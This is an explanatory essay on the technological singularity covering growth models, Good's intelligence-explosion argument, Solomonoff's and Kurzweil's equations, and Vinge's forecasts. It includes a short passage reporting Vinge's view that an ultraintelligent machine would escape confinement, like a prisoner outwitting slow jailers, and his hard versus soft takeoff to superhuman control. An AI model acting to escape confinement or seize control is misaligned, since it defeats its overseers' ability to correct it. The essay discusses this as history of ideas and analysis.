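# The technological singularity: what it means, Kurzweil's six epochs, and the case against an intelligence explosion

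## What "singularity" means, and the growth curves behind the word

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point or period at which technological change, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, happens faster than people would ordinarily expect. Some writers use the term for a stretch of very steep progress in computing, others for the arrival of a machine whose actions no human can foresee, and others for a runaway process in which machines design better machines. The idea dates from the 1950s, and by 2026 the heads of several AI companies were claiming that the singularity had begun.

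The word "singularity" comes from mathematics and physics. In mathematics, it is a point where a function stops behaving well, for instance by having no finite value. The usual example is 1/x, which equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, but has no value at x = 0 because division by zero is undefined. In physics, the best-known singularity is at the centre of a black hole. According to general relativity, the curvature of spacetime can increase without limit there, and the path of an infalling particle stops after a finite time. *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that many physicists take this as a sign that the theory breaks down there, while others hope for new physics.

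The idea of a breakdown also applies to technology. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) argues that when a growth formula goes to infinity on some date, the formula has probably reached the limit of its use, and some factor the modeller left out will take over near that date. Most versions of the idea don't require anything to become infinite, so he thinks critics are wrong to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical on the grounds that nothing real does.

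A black hole also has an event horizon, the boundary from behind which no light reaches an outside observer, and nothing has to be infinite there. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularise the singularity, says he means the horizon. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) told a critic that "discussions of infinity are not relevant" and that the metaphor implies only that the singularity is hard to see past. The word "singularity" is used for two different arguments, that some quantity will become infinite and that nobody can see beyond a certain date.

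### Three claims under one name

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, sorted claims about the singularity into three schools in *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), a post on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He gave each school a core claim and a stronger one.

Kurzweil's school, accelerating change, holds that technological change speeds up because each advance helps produce the next, so people are wrong to expect only about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes. In the strong version of the claim, technological change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when new inventions, including artificial intelligence, will arrive.

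Yudkowsky calls another school the event horizon and credits it to Vernor Vinge, the science-fiction writer who popularized the word "singularity". Human brains have produced all technology so far. The school's core claim is that once technology produces something smarter than a human brain, the future will differ in kind from the past. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because a person would have to be at least as smart as a superhuman intelligence to know what it would do. Yudkowsky gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Anyone who could predict its moves would have to play at its level.

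The intelligence explosion school follows the British mathematician I. J. Good, and Yudkowsky belongs to it. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. People with brain-computer interfaces could in principle use their extra intelligence to design better interfaces. When AI systems repeatedly build better successors, the process is called recursive self-improvement. The strong claim is that, before hitting physical limits, the loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction and produces superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field.

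The chain-reaction comparison holds only if each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement leads to 0.9 more, a single first step yields about ten improvements in all and the process dies out. If each leads to 1.1 more, the expected number grows until something outside the model intervenes. With a fixed delay between rounds, a factor of 1.1 gives steady percentage growth, which could still be quite slow if the delay is long. The "explosion" in the strong claim therefore also requires quick rounds, which Yudkowsky expects because the work would run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons.

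The core claims support one another, but the strong claims, as Yudkowsky points out, tend to contradict one another. For example, someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is predicting what minds smarter than any human will do, which the strong event-horizon claim rules out. The forecast also assumes that progress will keep to its old schedule after much faster minds have taken over the research, whereas under the strong intelligence-explosion claim it would run far ahead. The event horizon and the intelligence explosion also conflict, though less sharply, because saying that the loop will race to superintelligence is a prediction about a supposedly unpredictable period.

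The strong event-horizon claim looks like the weakest of these. A chess player who cannot name Deep Blue's next move can still predict, with some confidence, that Deep Blue will win. Kurzweil similarly says that seeing past his own horizon is difficult, but that people can still use reason to make meaningful statements about what lies beyond it.

Distinguishing the schools matters because an objection to one may not apply to another. Muehlhauser (2012), for example, argued for an intelligence explosion but explicitly did not assume that Moore's law would continue, that technological trends are exponential, or even that AI progress will accelerate. Refuting all of Kurzweil's curves would therefore not refute that argument.

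Yudkowsky's three schools are also a simplification. Sandberg lists nine senses of "technological singularity" in the literature. Several overlap with Yudkowsky's, but others don't, such as a shift to a new form of organisation, as when single cells gave rise to multicellular life, or a crisis brought on by rising complexity. Another sense, nearly the opposite of the popular one, puts the singularity at the inflection point, when technology is developing fastest and is about to slow down. Yudkowsky had already objected that this usage is a bare definition from which nothing follows. Sandberg also lists literally infinite progress, but remarks that few people, if any, find it plausible.

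### One equation for growth

A single equation covers most of the curves in this debate:

dy/dt = k·y^p

Here y is the quantity that is growing, dy/dt is how fast it grows, and k is a constant that scales that speed. The exponent p determines how strongly the current size of y affects its growth. Let y start at 1 and let k be 0.1 per year, so growth starts at 10% a year for any p.

| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 (exponential) | p = 2 (hyperbolic) |
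|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 20 | 4 | 7.39 | no value |
| 100 | 36 | about 22,000 | no value |

With p = 1, growth is exponential. The percentage rate stays constant and y doubles every 6.9 years. With p = 0.5, the percentage rate falls as y grows, so the first doubling takes 8.3 years, the next 11.7, and the third 16.6. With p = 2, growth is hyperbolic and the percentage rate rises as y grows. The first doubling takes 5 years, the next 2.5, then 1.25, and so on. These times add up to 10 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that period. The solution is y = 1/(1 − 0.1t), which is the function 1/x again, with x = 1 − 0.1t reaching zero in year ten.

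Fast growth and a true mathematical singularity are therefore different things. If the exponential grows ten times as fast, with k = 1, y passes 22,000 in the tenth year but is still finite. The hyperbolic case still reaches infinity at a tenth of its original pace, in year 100. Any p above 1 eventually produces such a date; with p = 1.1 and the original k, it also falls in year 100. A rising percentage growth rate alone does not guarantee a singularity. Sandberg discusses examples from the roboticist Hans Moravec in which the growth rate increases with the logarithm of y. This produces a "double exponential", which outpaces any ordinary exponential but stays finite at every date. If the rate increases with the square of the logarithm, y does reach infinity in finite time.

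In The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil writes that growth rates before the middle of the century will look almost vertical but "will still be finite". He also writes that technology is approaching the "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend becomes noticeable and then explosive. But an exponential has no knee. On a chart of the p = 1 column up to year 50, y ends at 148 and the curve seems to bend somewhere in the thirties. On a chart up to year 100, 148 is less than 1% of the height, so the first fifty years look flat and the bend moves to the eighties. The writer Kevin Kelly made this objection in his online book The Technium, where he says the moment when an exponential appears to shoot up will always be "just about now".

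In his reply, Kurzweil agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere but argued that its consequences differ. Only a few thousand scientists cared when the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, but the network's later growth from 10 million to 80 million, on a curve of the same shape, had far greater effects. This is a fair answer, but it makes a moment's significance depend on how much computing or connection it takes to change people's lives, which nobody can read off the curve.

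Human population followed a hyperbolic curve fairly well for a long time. Sandberg describes a model by the economist Michael Kremer that could explain why p = 2. In the model, more people have more ideas, so technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to population. Better technology feeds more people, so population grows in step with technology. Population therefore grows at a percentage rate proportional to its own size, which is the equation above with p = 2. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to population data. It reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date they put in the title of their article in *Science*. From about 1970 the actual population diverged from the curve.

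The economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, whose argument Sandberg sets out, would rule out such equations from the start. They hold that infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible, which excludes p above 1, and that knowledge should not begin from nothing at a definite date, which excludes p below 1 (extended backwards, the p = 0.5 column reaches zero twenty years before the start). That leaves only exponential growth. Sandberg replies that a model need not hold for all time. A hyperbolic curve can describe the present and near future accurately and fail later. The population record seems to support him, since the curve fitted well but stopped fitting long before it reached infinity.

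### The curve that levels off

Logistic growth adds a ceiling K to the exponential:

dy/dt = k·y·(1 − y/K)

While y is small compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and the equation is almost the exponential one. As y nears K, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops, which gives an S-shaped curve that is steepest at the halfway point. Growth uses resources, which is a general reason to expect a ceiling. Sandberg notes that even colonising space would not sustain exponential growth for ever, since the volume reachable at the speed of light grows only with the cube of time. He adds that the case for a ceiling on knowledge is less obvious.

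Early data give almost no information about where the ceiling is. With k = 0.1 and a starting value of 1 again, and a ceiling of 100, the logistic curve reaches 2.67 after ten years and the exponential reaches 2.72. After twenty years they reach 6.9 and 7.4. With a ceiling of 1,000, the logistic curve reaches 7.3 after twenty years. An observer whose measurements are off by 10% could not tell, after two decades, whether the limit is 100, 1,000 or nonexistent, though by year 100 the exponential is more than 200 times as high as the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100. The logistic and exponential curves differ clearly only when y is already a good fraction of the ceiling.

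AI researchers have had this dispute over data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's "time horizon" is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. For GPT-4, released in 2023, it is about four minutes. METR reads the growth in time horizons as exponential. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to fifteen leading models, the latest from November 2025, and found that its inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. Their curve had an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's. The comparison favours the logistic curve, because METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons, while squared error in raw units depends mostly on the few largest values. Ge and colleagues say that the two fits are not directly comparable.

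Their more interesting argument is about how an exponential might arise. They treat a model's ability as the product of separate technologies, here the base language model and its later training in step-by-step reasoning, each with its own S-curve. The product of S-curves that take off one after another can look exponential while new ones keep arriving, but it levels off after the last. On this account, extending the trend means assuming that more breakthroughs will come. They do not claim to have shown that a plateau is coming, and they grant that data alone cannot rule out either curve. Eight months later, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) criticized METR's chart and redrew it from METR's public data, but still found an exponential rise.

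Any claim that a singularity is coming, or has come, needs to specify which quantity is growing and with what p. Kurzweil usually means the power of information technology, such as the amount of computing a dollar buys, and his claim doesn't need p to be above 1. In an intelligence explosion, the quantity is intelligence itself, which has no agreed unit, and p depends on the unit. If METR's horizon grows exponentially in minutes, its logarithm grows linearly, with p = 0, and it is not obvious which of the two better measures capability. Machines also don't need to improve at an accelerating rate to overtake humans. In one of the simplest models that Sandberg describes, human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year. People notice little while machines are far below them, but machine intelligence then passes through the narrow human range and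 keeps rising.

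## 1958 to 1993: von Neumann, Good and Vinge

The use of "singularity" for the future of technology goes back to an obituary of John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. He was a Hungarian-born mathematician who founded game theory and did early work on electronic computing. In *John von Neumann*, his friend and fellow mathematician Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how technology and ways of living kept changing faster. Ulam wrote that this gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

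Ulam recorded the remark only in that one sentence, as a paraphrase. It gives no date or growth curve and doesn't mention machine intelligence, although von Neumann had spent his last years on the theory of computing and the workings of the nervous system. Human affairs "as we know them" could end through change as well as catastrophe. "Essential singularity" is also a mathematical term for a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. Von Neumann certainly knew the term, but Ulam doesn't indicate whether he had it in mind.

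Ulam also judged that his friend von Neumann had mostly been right in his guesses about the events leading to the Second World War and about the war itself. After the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost immediately, but it never came. Ulam suspected that von Neumann took too rational a view of history, perhaps because of game theory.

### A population curve with an end date

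In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published the *Science* article that had world population reaching infinity on 13 November 2026. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does with fruit flies in a milk bottle. The three argued that people are different because they communicate. A larger population can cooperate better against nature, so it may grow at a higher percentage rate. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained

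N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. This is almost exactly the hyperbolic case of the growth equation, with p = 2. The typical error against the 24 estimates was about 7%. The margin on the end date was five and a half years either way, so nobody should have taken the exact day seriously. Von Foerster and his colleagues also worked out that Charlemagne, with the data available in his time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

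The table compares their formula with rounded figures for actual world population.

| Year | Yearly growth on the curve | Population on the curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1.7% | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion |
| 1990 | 2.7% | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 3.7% | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2010 | 5.9% | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2020 | 14% | 27 billion | 7.8 billion |

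Writers disagree about when population left the curve, mostly because they are measuring different things. The percentage growth rate peaked at about 2% in the late 1960s and then fell, while the formula needed it to keep rising. That fits Sandberg's date of about 1970. But total population was already above the curve, so it took longer to fall behind. Umpleby lists a 1987 follow-up titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was ahead of the curve even in 1994, halfway to doomsday. The article *End of the world in 2026?* puts the departure at around 2000. Judged by total population alone, the forecast still looked good for about 25 years after the mechanism behind it had failed.

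The same article faults the formula for leaving out finite resources. Some limit had to exist, since with one year left the population would have to double in six months, less than the length of a pregnancy. But food production kept up, and growth slowed instead because people had fewer children as they became richer and healthier. In terms of Kremer's model, more people still produced more ideas, which still produced more food, but the extra food no longer led to more people.

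On 7 October 2026, five weeks before the date on which von Foerster's formula predicts an infinite population, it gives about 1.7 trillion people. The actual population is a little over 8 billion. This is a clear test of a forecast that some quantity will become infinite on a given date, and the formula was wrong by a factor of about 200 despite fitting nearly two thousand years of data. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that von Foerster did not believe in the literal infinity and used it to draw attention to population growth, and the *Science* article called for smaller families. Still, the error shows that a long, close fit reveals little about whether the cause of the growth will last.

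The loop could start again if new ideas led to more researchers by some means other than feeding families. A few years later, I. J. Good proposed that machines would design other machines.

### Good's argument, premise by premise

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the expectation that machines will overtake people to Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He also finds an early version of Good's argument in 1959. The version usually quoted is from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good opened that paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, but most of the paper is about the brain. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, a guess that has held up well.

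Good begins by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. This compares the machine with one person at a time, but computers are the work of thousands of people. A machine could outdo every engineer individually and still get less done than all of them together. That is less likely if the machine far surpasses each person and its program is easy to copy, but the definition alone does not rule it out. The definition also does not show that such a machine is possible.

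Good then observes that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any person. He concludes that it could design machines better than itself. People designed the first machine, so a better designer should be able to improve on it, but only under two conditions that Good does not state: people had already done about the best they could, and a better design is within reach. Both are plausible, at least for the first few rounds. A larger worry is that somebody must also test the design and manufacture the parts, and a cleverer designer does not shorten that work in proportion.

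Good says that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but it does not follow just from each machine being able to design a better one. The machines could improve by ever smaller steps, or by equal steps that take longer and longer. Good's conclusion also requires a premise he leaves out, that the machines' ability to make improvements grows at least as fast as the difficulty of the improvements that remain. If the two grow at the same rate, each round takes as long as the last, which gives steady exponential growth. For machines to leave human intelligence far behind in a sudden burst, as Good pictures, their ability has to grow faster than the difficulty.

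The essay *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* disputes this point. It compares intelligence to a searchlight for undiscovered things. A brighter light helps only if its reach grows faster than the distance between one discovery and the next, and the author sees no good reason to assume that it would. The essay is right to compare these two rates of growth, but it goes too far in requiring the light to reach "much farther" each time. Any lasting advantage over the growing distance is enough for acceleration, though a small one makes the process slower to start. Neither Good nor his critic measured anything, so at this stage there was no justification for Good's "unquestionably" or for confidence that the explosion could not happen.

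Good famously wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He therefore expected the machine itself to supply the solution to the control problem. This is somewhat circular, since people would have to trust the machine's advice before they knew how to make it trustworthy. The explosion could happen whether or not the machine was docile, so the condition affects only whether people would benefit.

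Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. One wrong forecast at slightly better than even odds is weak evidence against a forecaster, and his argument about what would happen after such a machine exists doesn't depend on when it arrives. But the failure does count against his judgment of how hard the first machine would be to build, and he had no separate method for judging how hard the later ones would be.

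### Solomonoff's infinity point

Twenty years after Good, the American computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the theory of machine learning, made numerical estimates for the loop. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) distinguishes three levels of machine: one with about the problem-solving ability of one human, one with the capacity of the whole computer science community, and one with many times that capacity. These distinctions address the gap in Good's definition. Solomonoff thought that going from the first level to the second would take about ten years, mainly because people would have to build ten thousand copies of the human-level machine.

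The cost of computing was then halving about every four years. Solomonoff reasoned that once artificial researchers matched the human ones in number, research would go twice as fast and the halving time would fall to two years. A simplified version of what happens next, which is not in his paper, is to let each doubling of computer speed halve the time to the next doubling:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

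Infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, as on the hyperbolic curve. The computers are twice as fast after two years, four times as fast after three, and eight times after three and a half.

Good's argument depends on an unstated premise, that every doubling takes the same amount of research. If each doubling instead takes one and a half times as much research as the one before, the intervals shrink by a quarter each time rather than by half, and growth reaches infinity after 8 years. If each takes twice as much, the intervals stay at 2 years, and growth is exponential and never reaches infinity. If each takes three times as much, the intervals lengthen to 3 years, then 4.5, then 6.75.

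Solomonoff's own model has two equations:

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Here c is the size of the research community, people and machines together, with the human community counted as 1. The computing power that a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1. R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers, and R = 1 means that a year's spending at the starting price would buy the equal of the whole human community. The first equation says that money buys researchers, and buys more of them as computing gets cheaper. The second says that computing gets cheaper at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers. A is 0.173, which makes x double every four years if c stays at 1. Together they give

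dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

When c is large, the c² term dominates and growth is hyperbolic, as it was for von Foerster's population. Solomonoff calculated that c becomes infinite after 4.62 years if R is 1, 11.11 years if R is 0.1, and 21.51 years if R is 0.01. (Solving the equation exactly gives 4.52, 11.00 and 21.38 years.) Cutting the budget to a hundredth therefore makes the wait less than five times as long, because in this model most of the growth in c comes from falling prices.

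He guessed that hardware equal to one human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would cost 100 billion. By 2025, after forty years of repeated halving, the price would fall to 100 million. Spending ten million a year from then on would make R equal to 0.1 and put the infinity point in about 2036. These figures cover only the hardware. The software depended on a general theory of problem solving, which he thought could take anywhere from one to fifty years.

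Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations have stopped being valid. He thought the weak point was the assumption that computing costs would keep falling, since this had so far depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He claimed only that a hundredfold growth in research capacity within those eleven years was very likely. To show how large that would be, he asked readers to imagine relativity, quantum mechanics, aircraft, space travel, nuclear weapons and computers all arriving in a single year.

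The simple series also shows where a limit would appear. Its tenth doubling takes about a day and a half, during which someone would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of hardware. If a doubling can never take less than three months, speed no longer becomes infinite in a finite time, and computers end up getting sixteen times faster every year. People living through that might not care about the difference, but the finite-time result depends on there being no fixed delay anywhere in the loop.

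Solomonoff suggested in an afterthought that a machine n times as large would do more than n times as much science, because its parts could share ideas far better than separate people can by talking. If he was right, ability would rise faster than he assumed in his equations. He offered no evidence beyond the comparison with human scientists.

### Vinge's four routes and his window

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, connected von Neumann's term "singularity" with Good's idea of an ultraintelligent machine. In a short column in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a kind of singularity, as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He gave a fuller account in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper he presented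 at a NASA-sponsored symposium. There he noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity.

Vinge described four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. People might build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network might "wake up", together with its users, as a superhuman entity. The interface between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. Vinge called the network and interface routes "intelligence amplification", and he thought this was very likely easier than pure AI because the human brain can already do the hardest parts. Unlike Good's explosion, then, Vinge's singularity doesn't require a machine that replaces people.

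Vinge based his dates mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030, and in notes he added in 2003 (Vinge 2013, in *Technological Singularity*), he still considered this range reasonable. His 25-year range is more cautious than von Foerster's date, and he gave it as a personal expectation rather than calculating it from an equation. The early end of the range has passed without the event, and the late end is a little over four years away.

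Vinge also described what failure would look like, which few enthusiasts did. Engineers might prove unable to automate the design work that better hardware requires, and hardware performance would then level off in the early 2000s. In 2003 he added what he now considered the strongest argument against a singularity, that hardware might keep improving but nobody would be able to organise it into a superhuman mind. He proposed a half-joking law that the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. If so, exponential progress in hardware would yield only linear progress in software.

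Vinge also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. His example suggests a possible weakness in Solomonoff's model, in which a hundred times as many researchers make a hundred times the progress. If some discoveries need a better kind of mind, adding more minds of the same kind will not produce them.

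Vinge was much more pessimistic than Good about control. He thought an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He argued that confining it would fail, just as a person locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly would eventually find a way out. Any built-in rules strict enough to work, he added, would make the machine less able than its unrestricted competitors. He also expected competition between countries and companies to defeat a ban on such machines. In later notes, he contrasted a "hard takeoff", a transition to superhuman control taking a few hundred hours, with a "soft takeoff" lasting decades or more than a century, which would leave far more room for planning.

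### Predicting the event but not its results

Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their galactic empires millions of years ahead, but their most careful extrapolations now led to an unknowable future that would arrive soon. He said people would have to discard their old models at the singularity.

It is consistent to predict an event while denying that anyone can predict its results. A person can know that a lottery draw will take place on Saturday without knowing the winning numbers. But that person still knows which numbers are possible and roughly how likely a given ticket is to win. Someone who knew nothing at all about the world after superhuman intelligence would have to allow that it might be much like the world before, and would have no grounds for Vinge's claim, in the first lines of his 1993 paper, that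 the human era will end shortly afterwards.

Vinge made several predictions despite his image of a wall. He expected faster progress, still more intelligent successors and the failure of confinement. He also expected the new minds to communicate at far higher bandwidth than speech, and to copy and merge parts of themselves. He even wrote that the "best guesses" about the later world would come from thinking about strong superhumanity. Faster progress follows from his argument, but the merging of selves is a guess about what such minds would choose to do. His argument supports only the claim that the details can't be predicted, which is a serious problem for a novelist but leaves broad forecasts possible.

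The largest gap in knowledge is what a superhuman mind's goals would be. People can predict that Deep Blue will win only because they know it is trying to win. If they knew what a superhuman mind was trying to achieve, they could predict much about the outcome in the same way. How well people can foresee the future after a singularity therefore depends heavily on whether they choose the machines' goals and succeed in building them in. Good relied on the machine's docility to solve this problem.

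Solomonoff had expected the future to become easier to predict, because very intelligent machines with better models and far more computing power could forecast the effects of social decisions much better than people ever had. He saw limits to this, and one would apply however intelligent the machine was, since publishing a forecast can change what people do. A machine might have two possible forecasts, one in which many people get hurt and one in which nobody does, and whichever it published would come true. Someone would have to give the machine ethical guidelines for choosing between them, or make the choice for it.

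## 1999 to 2022: Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and its critics

Solomonoff and Vinge both relied on computers getting steadily cheaper, and both worried that the trend might stop. Ray Kurzweil thought it would continue because of what he called the law of accelerating returns. He proposed the law in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and developed it in a long essay in 2001 and in *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. Unlike Good's argument, the law doesn't require a machine that redesigns itself. Kurzweil applies it to evolution in general and treats technology as evolution's latest stage.

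The law's core claim is that each stage builds the tools of the next. In *Kurzweil's Law*, Kurzweil (2004) writes that evolution created humans, humans created technology, and humans now use advanced technology to create more of it. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) gives DNA as an early example, because a reliable record of what had worked sped up later biological evolution. Computer-aided design is a recent example. *Merging of Mind and Machine*, a version of the argument in Scientific American, says that the time between important events shrinks as a result.

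Kurzweil accepts that progress in each method of computing, which he calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve and eventually levels off. But he argues that engineers switch to a new method when the old one nears its limit, so the successive S-curves together form an exponential. He plotted the computing speed per $1,000 of 49 machines, starting with the equipment used for the 1890 US census. The machines fall into five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last of these. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

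Kurzweil's plot curved upward instead of following the straight line of a simple exponential. The doubling time fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to about one year by 2001. He argues that cheaper computing attracts more investment in computing, so the growth rate itself grows.

Whether a series of S-curves adds up to an exponential depends on the size and timing of each new curve. Suppose a new technology arrives every ten years and levels off at ten times the power of the last. Total power then rises about tenfold per decade. If each new technology adds only as much power as the first did, the total rises in a straight line. If the ceilings still rise tenfold but the waits double, from 10 years to 20 to 40, the percentage growth rate keeps falling. Kurzweil's evidence that the pattern is regular is a small sample of four past paradigm changes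 in computing. He assumes that new breakthroughs will keep arriving on schedule, the same assumption that Ge and colleagues found behind METR's trend.

Kurzweil answers the objection that everything that grows runs out of resources, like rabbits in a new habitat. He says that an evolutionary process draws on the order it has already built up and on the variety of its surroundings, and that neither runs short. Matter and energy do limit computing, but he estimates that people won't approach those limits this century.

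### The equations of 2001

The essay includes a small mathematical model. V is the computing power that a given sum buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and C1 and C2 are constants:

V = C1·W

W = C2·∫V dt

By the first equation, better knowledge gives proportionally better computers. By the second, knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power. Together they give

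dW/dt = C1·C2·W

This is the growth equation with p = 1, so knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially. (Strictly, the essay's version starts from zero knowledge and would stay there for ever, so the model needs a starting stock.)

The exponential comes from the first assumption, that computing power rises in proportion to knowledge. Kurzweil calls this conservative, because independent innovations usually multiply each other's effects. But if computing power rose with the square of knowledge, both would reach infinity on a finite date, which he says will not happen. If it rose with the square root, the percentage growth rate would keep falling. Nobody has a separate measure of knowledge, so data on computers can't show which version is right. In the second equation, Kurzweil also assumes that a unit of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge, but economists have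 since found that ideas get harder to find.

Kurzweil then adds N, the amount people spend on computing, which also grows exponentially:

W = C2·∫N·V dt

If N starts at 1 and grows at rate n, and a stands for C1·C2, the solution is

W = W0·exp[(a/n)·(e^(nt) − 1)]

where W0 is the starting stock of knowledge. The exponent itself grows exponentially, so this is a true double exponential. The essay gives a different solution, V = Ca·(Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t), and calls that a double exponential, but it is not one. Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the formula reduces to a constant raised to a multiple of t². On that curve the growth rate rises by the same amount every year instead of by the same percentage. Kurzweil's conclusion does follow from his assumptions, but he got the algebra wrong.

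The assumption about N is harder to repair. If spending on computing starts at 1% of the economy and grows 10% a year while the economy grows 3%, it takes up the whole economy after 70 years. The second level of growth therefore has to end within a lifetime or so, unless the economy speeds up too. Kurzweil expects it will, but then the model depends on the general acceleration he wants it to explain.

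He also fitted a formula to the data on the 49 machines, and this one really is a double exponential:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^[6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11]

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2050 | 4 × 10^26 | 8 months |
| 2100 | 2 × 10^58 | 4 months |

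Kurzweil put the human brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, from 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. He concluded from the formula that $1,000 would buy one brain's worth of computing in about 2023 and ten billion brains' worth in about 2049. Both dates do follow from the formula. He was also right that the brain estimate hardly affects them, since a tenfold error moves the first date by only about three years. The formula's rising growth rate matters more. If the doubling time is fixed at its value for 2000, the first date moves to 2028 and the second to 2068. From 2000 onwards he also counts the cheaper calculations that neural networks use, which by his own figures makes the dates about six years earlier.

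Kurzweil's projection for the late 21st century conflicts with his remark about physical limits. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second, and only if all its mass becomes energy. Under Kurzweil's formula, the computing power that $1,000 buys passes that figure in about 2090. By 2100, $1,000 would have to buy as much computing power as about 40,000 tonnes of matter working at Lloyd's limit. So either the growth rate stops rising well before the end of the century, or computing reaches the limits that he thought were further off.

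### "Twenty thousand years of progress"

Kurzweil says that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. From this he gets his best-known figure, that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. By the same reasoning, the century's first 25 years will bring 100 years' worth.

Both figures are right only if each decade runs from its first day at the rate it reaches on its last. The first decade then counts as 20 years of progress, the second as 40, and half of the third as another 40, which makes 100 after 25 years. Ten such decades add up to 20,460. But a rate that doubles smoothly over ten years is lower than its final value until the end. Adding up progress continuously from 2000 gives

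progress after T years = 14.43 × (2^(T/10) − 1)

which comes to about 67 years of progress after 25 years, and about 14,800 after a century.

This changes the forecast only slightly. With smooth doubling, a century's progress takes 30 years instead of 25, and 20,000 years' progress takes 104 years instead of 100. Kurzweil's claim that the twenty-first century will see about a thousand times as much change as the twentieth is unaffected, because ten doublings make 1,024 with either method.

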